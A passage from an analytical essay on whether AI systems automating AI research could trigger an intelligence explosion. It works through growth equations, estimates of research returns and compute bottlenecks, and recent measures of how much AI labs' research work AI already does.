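Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this changes the equation. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. If the number of chips stays the same, R grows in proportion to S, and we can put S in place of R:

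dS/dt = S^a × S^(1−b) = S^(1+a−b)

Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S = S^(a−b)

There are three cases:

- If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and S goes to infinity at a definite date.
- If a equals b, the growth rate never changes, and S grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest.
- If a is smaller than b, the growth rate falls. S keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

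I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, an explosion follows only in the first case.

Ord points out that S measures efficiency, so the amount of research labour grows explosively in the model, not its intelligence. Machines could also work on making themselves smarter, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. Its other limitation is that it starts on the day AI can do all the research, so we would still need forecasts of what machines can do to predict when that day will come.

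### Small errors and different futures

Each time S doubles, the growth rate is 2^(a−b) times what it was, so each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Call this ratio q. If the first doubling takes 2 years and q is less than 1, infinitely many doublings take

2 + 2q + 2q² + … = 2/(1 − q) years

When q is one half, this is the four-year sum that Chalmers traced to Solomonoff. Other values of q give very different results:

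| q | a − b | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 13 years | 20 years |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 19 years | 200 years |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | −0.14 | 32 years | never |

Suppose researchers measure a as 0.6 and b as 0.5, and either could be wrong by 0.1. Then a − b could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, and q anything from about 1.07 to 0.81. Infinitely many doublings might fit into 11 years, or they might not fit into any finite time. A modest measurement error can thus change whether the model predicts a singularity, although every step is ordinary algebra. We could therefore be unable to predict a singularity from its inputs even if nothing about it were emergent.

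This looks less serious in the column for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better. Infinitely many doublings take 200 years when q is 0.99 and never finish when q is 1.0, but the time for ten doublings differs by only a year. The two cases differ in kind only if the doublings continue without limit, and physical limits will end any real process. Ord thinks the runaway curve could easily turn out to be the start of an S-curve, as exponential growth often does.

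Another limit is the time each pass through the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a training run can take three months or more. If three months were the minimum, there could be at most four generations a year, so progress would stay finite at any given date even if each generation were a hundred times better than the last. Growth can go to infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might shorten the loop by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one.

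Ord also questions the form of the equation. Economists use powers of S because they are convenient, but suppose instead that

dS/dt = S × ln S

The growth rate now rises forever, but S is finite at every date. If S starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Growth this fast would matter far more to people living through it than whether S ever became infinite.

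### Do the easy improvements come first?

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first, so a machine slightly smarter than its designers would also face harder problems than they did. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that good ideas get harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold up progress however fast everything else improves.

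The best-known evidence on how much research new ideas take comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. They found that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This finding shows that b is above zero for computer chips. To know whether a feedback loop would run away, however, we need to know whether b is above a. The same figures allow a rough answer. If S grows at a steady rate, then R^a × S^(−b) must stay constant, and it follows that

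a/b = (growth rate of S) / (growth rate of R)

In about forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 20 times, while research effort grew about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. So a/b was nearly 5. Chip progress is one of the clearest examples of ideas getting harder to find, yet it would fall well inside the runaway case if chips could do the research. People had to supply the extra effort because chips couldn't.

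Hanson and Thorstad are right that later improvements tend to be harder, but this doesn't determine whether progress slows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that research in general can accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work than the last, because more contributors work in parallel and use one another's methods and results.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated a/b for AI software from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. Chan's group calculates that if the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

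These estimates could be too high for two reasons. The software improved while companies were also buying more chips and better data, so counting only researchers overstates their contribution. A bottleneck also might not appear in past data if every input was growing at the time, and computing power for experiments may be such a bottleneck.

### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and the company bought no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power.

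How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), build this into the growth equation by making R depend on both research computing, K, and labour, L. Here are two simple formulas of the type they use, with K and L both equal to 1 today:

R = 1/(½/K + ½/L)

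R = (½√K + ½√L)²

Suppose K stays at 1 while L rises to 100. R rises only to 1.98 under the first formula, and it could never exceed 2 even with unlimited researchers. Under the second formula, R rises to about 30 and has no upper limit. If the first formula is more accurate, a loop that runs on software alone must eventually slow down, whatever the value of a/b.

Whitfill and Wu used company data to estimate how well labour can replace computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the limited data available rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest models grow, but nobody knows whether this is the case.

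Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate possibility in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They give computing a weight of about two thirds:

R = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

With a fixed K, R grows as S^(1/3), so doubling the number of AI researchers now raises research effort by only 26 per cent. Progress speeds up only if a/3 is greater than b, that is, if a/b is above 3. Effective returns fall about threefold, from the estimated 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6, which is below 1. The same historical data can therefore support either a runaway loop or one that fizzles out.

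Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that there may be workarounds for both compute-heavy experiments and slow training runs. One is to experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-4's loss. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. Oddly for the argument from emergence, an intelligence explosion is less likely if the behaviour of large models doesn't follow predictably from that of small ones, because to improve themselves machines would then need large experiments, which take more compute.

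There is some evidence that small experiments miss a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which new methods made language models about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. In an extreme case, they suggest, a model's capability might be

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until someone buys more chips. But they also point out that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. With no prospect of more chips, they might have looked for different methods.

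The supply of chips can also grow, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more computing. This loop is slower because companies have to build the chips and data centres. Chan and colleagues describe a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the site Interconnects, argues that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because as companies put more agents and computing power into a problem, more of the work is wasted or repeats what others have done. This would mean a small *a* in the equation. The argument is reasonable, but engineers might find ways to make agents coordinate better, so we need measurements to judge it.

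### How strong is the loop now?

People still do much of the work, so at present R need not grow as fast as S. Suppose that R grows as S^e. Then progress speeds up without any other help if

(a/b) × e > 1

With full automation and no shortage of chips, e is 1, and it could be higher if the machines also became better researchers. In Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case, e is one third.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the whole product for today's systems, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure what the models can do. They put a/b at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources for research had both been roughly tripling each year. They split e into two factors. One is how fast capability rises with efficiency, which they put at 6.5. In practice, this means that doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points to its score. The other factor,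 x, is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model one point better. The condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x must be above about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured x directly, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

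ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent a point. To reach 15 per cent, the engineers would have needed to become more than eleven times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The true figure could easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also describes how much faster people do their own tasks, which are only part of what research requires. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, 9 per cent falls to about 3 per cent.

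But other choices lead to the opposite result. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, a/b would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. That change alone would make the loop run away instead of fizzling out. However, research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up.

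The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the models were becoming more useful. If the first eight points made engineers 1.4 times as productive, the next eight must have multiplied their productivity by nearly 2.9 to reach a factor of four overall. That would be 13 per cent a point, close to the threshold.

In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is best read as weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average in 2025 and early 2026, and it provides little evidence about 2027.

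A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. Suppose each needs the same amount of computing today and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that one may be rapid, but even if it eventually needs no computing, the total only halves. They call this a growth spurt. To predict how long an acceleration would last, we would have to know which parts of the development process AI can improve, as well as how fast it is improving them now.

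### Counting the work that AI does

Another way to track this feedback loop is to measure how much of the research AI systems already do. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of this for its own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level in 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

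The method used to measure this striking rise has obvious weaknesses. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so Claude was judging its own role. The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and gain little if other tasks were limiting its progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met this problem, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

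The best score on the capability index has kept rising at close to its usual rate, though we might expect it to rise faster if AI-led work were already speeding up progress dramatically. This is only weak evidence against a strong loop, since much of the rise in AI-led work came after February 2026, and its effects may appear only in unreleased models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people, and that AI that can do so isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

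Chan and colleagues reach a similar view in their September 2026 paper. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. By some extrapolations, which they call tentative, AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

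The agreement on this between people at rival companies and some of the industry's best-known critics is notable, but it isn't a new measurement. The paper relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of a/b, Whitfill also worked on the calibration with Cunningham, and Eth and Davidson are both among Chan's co-authors. A small group of researchers is working from a small amount of data, so we shouldn't count their papers as independent confirmations.

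Forecasters outside this group have been more doubtful. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. These forecasts predate most of the rise in AI-led work.

Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from secrecy. To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but the companies have published little of this. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting figure, an outsider can't tell whether the share rose from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent or from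 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent.
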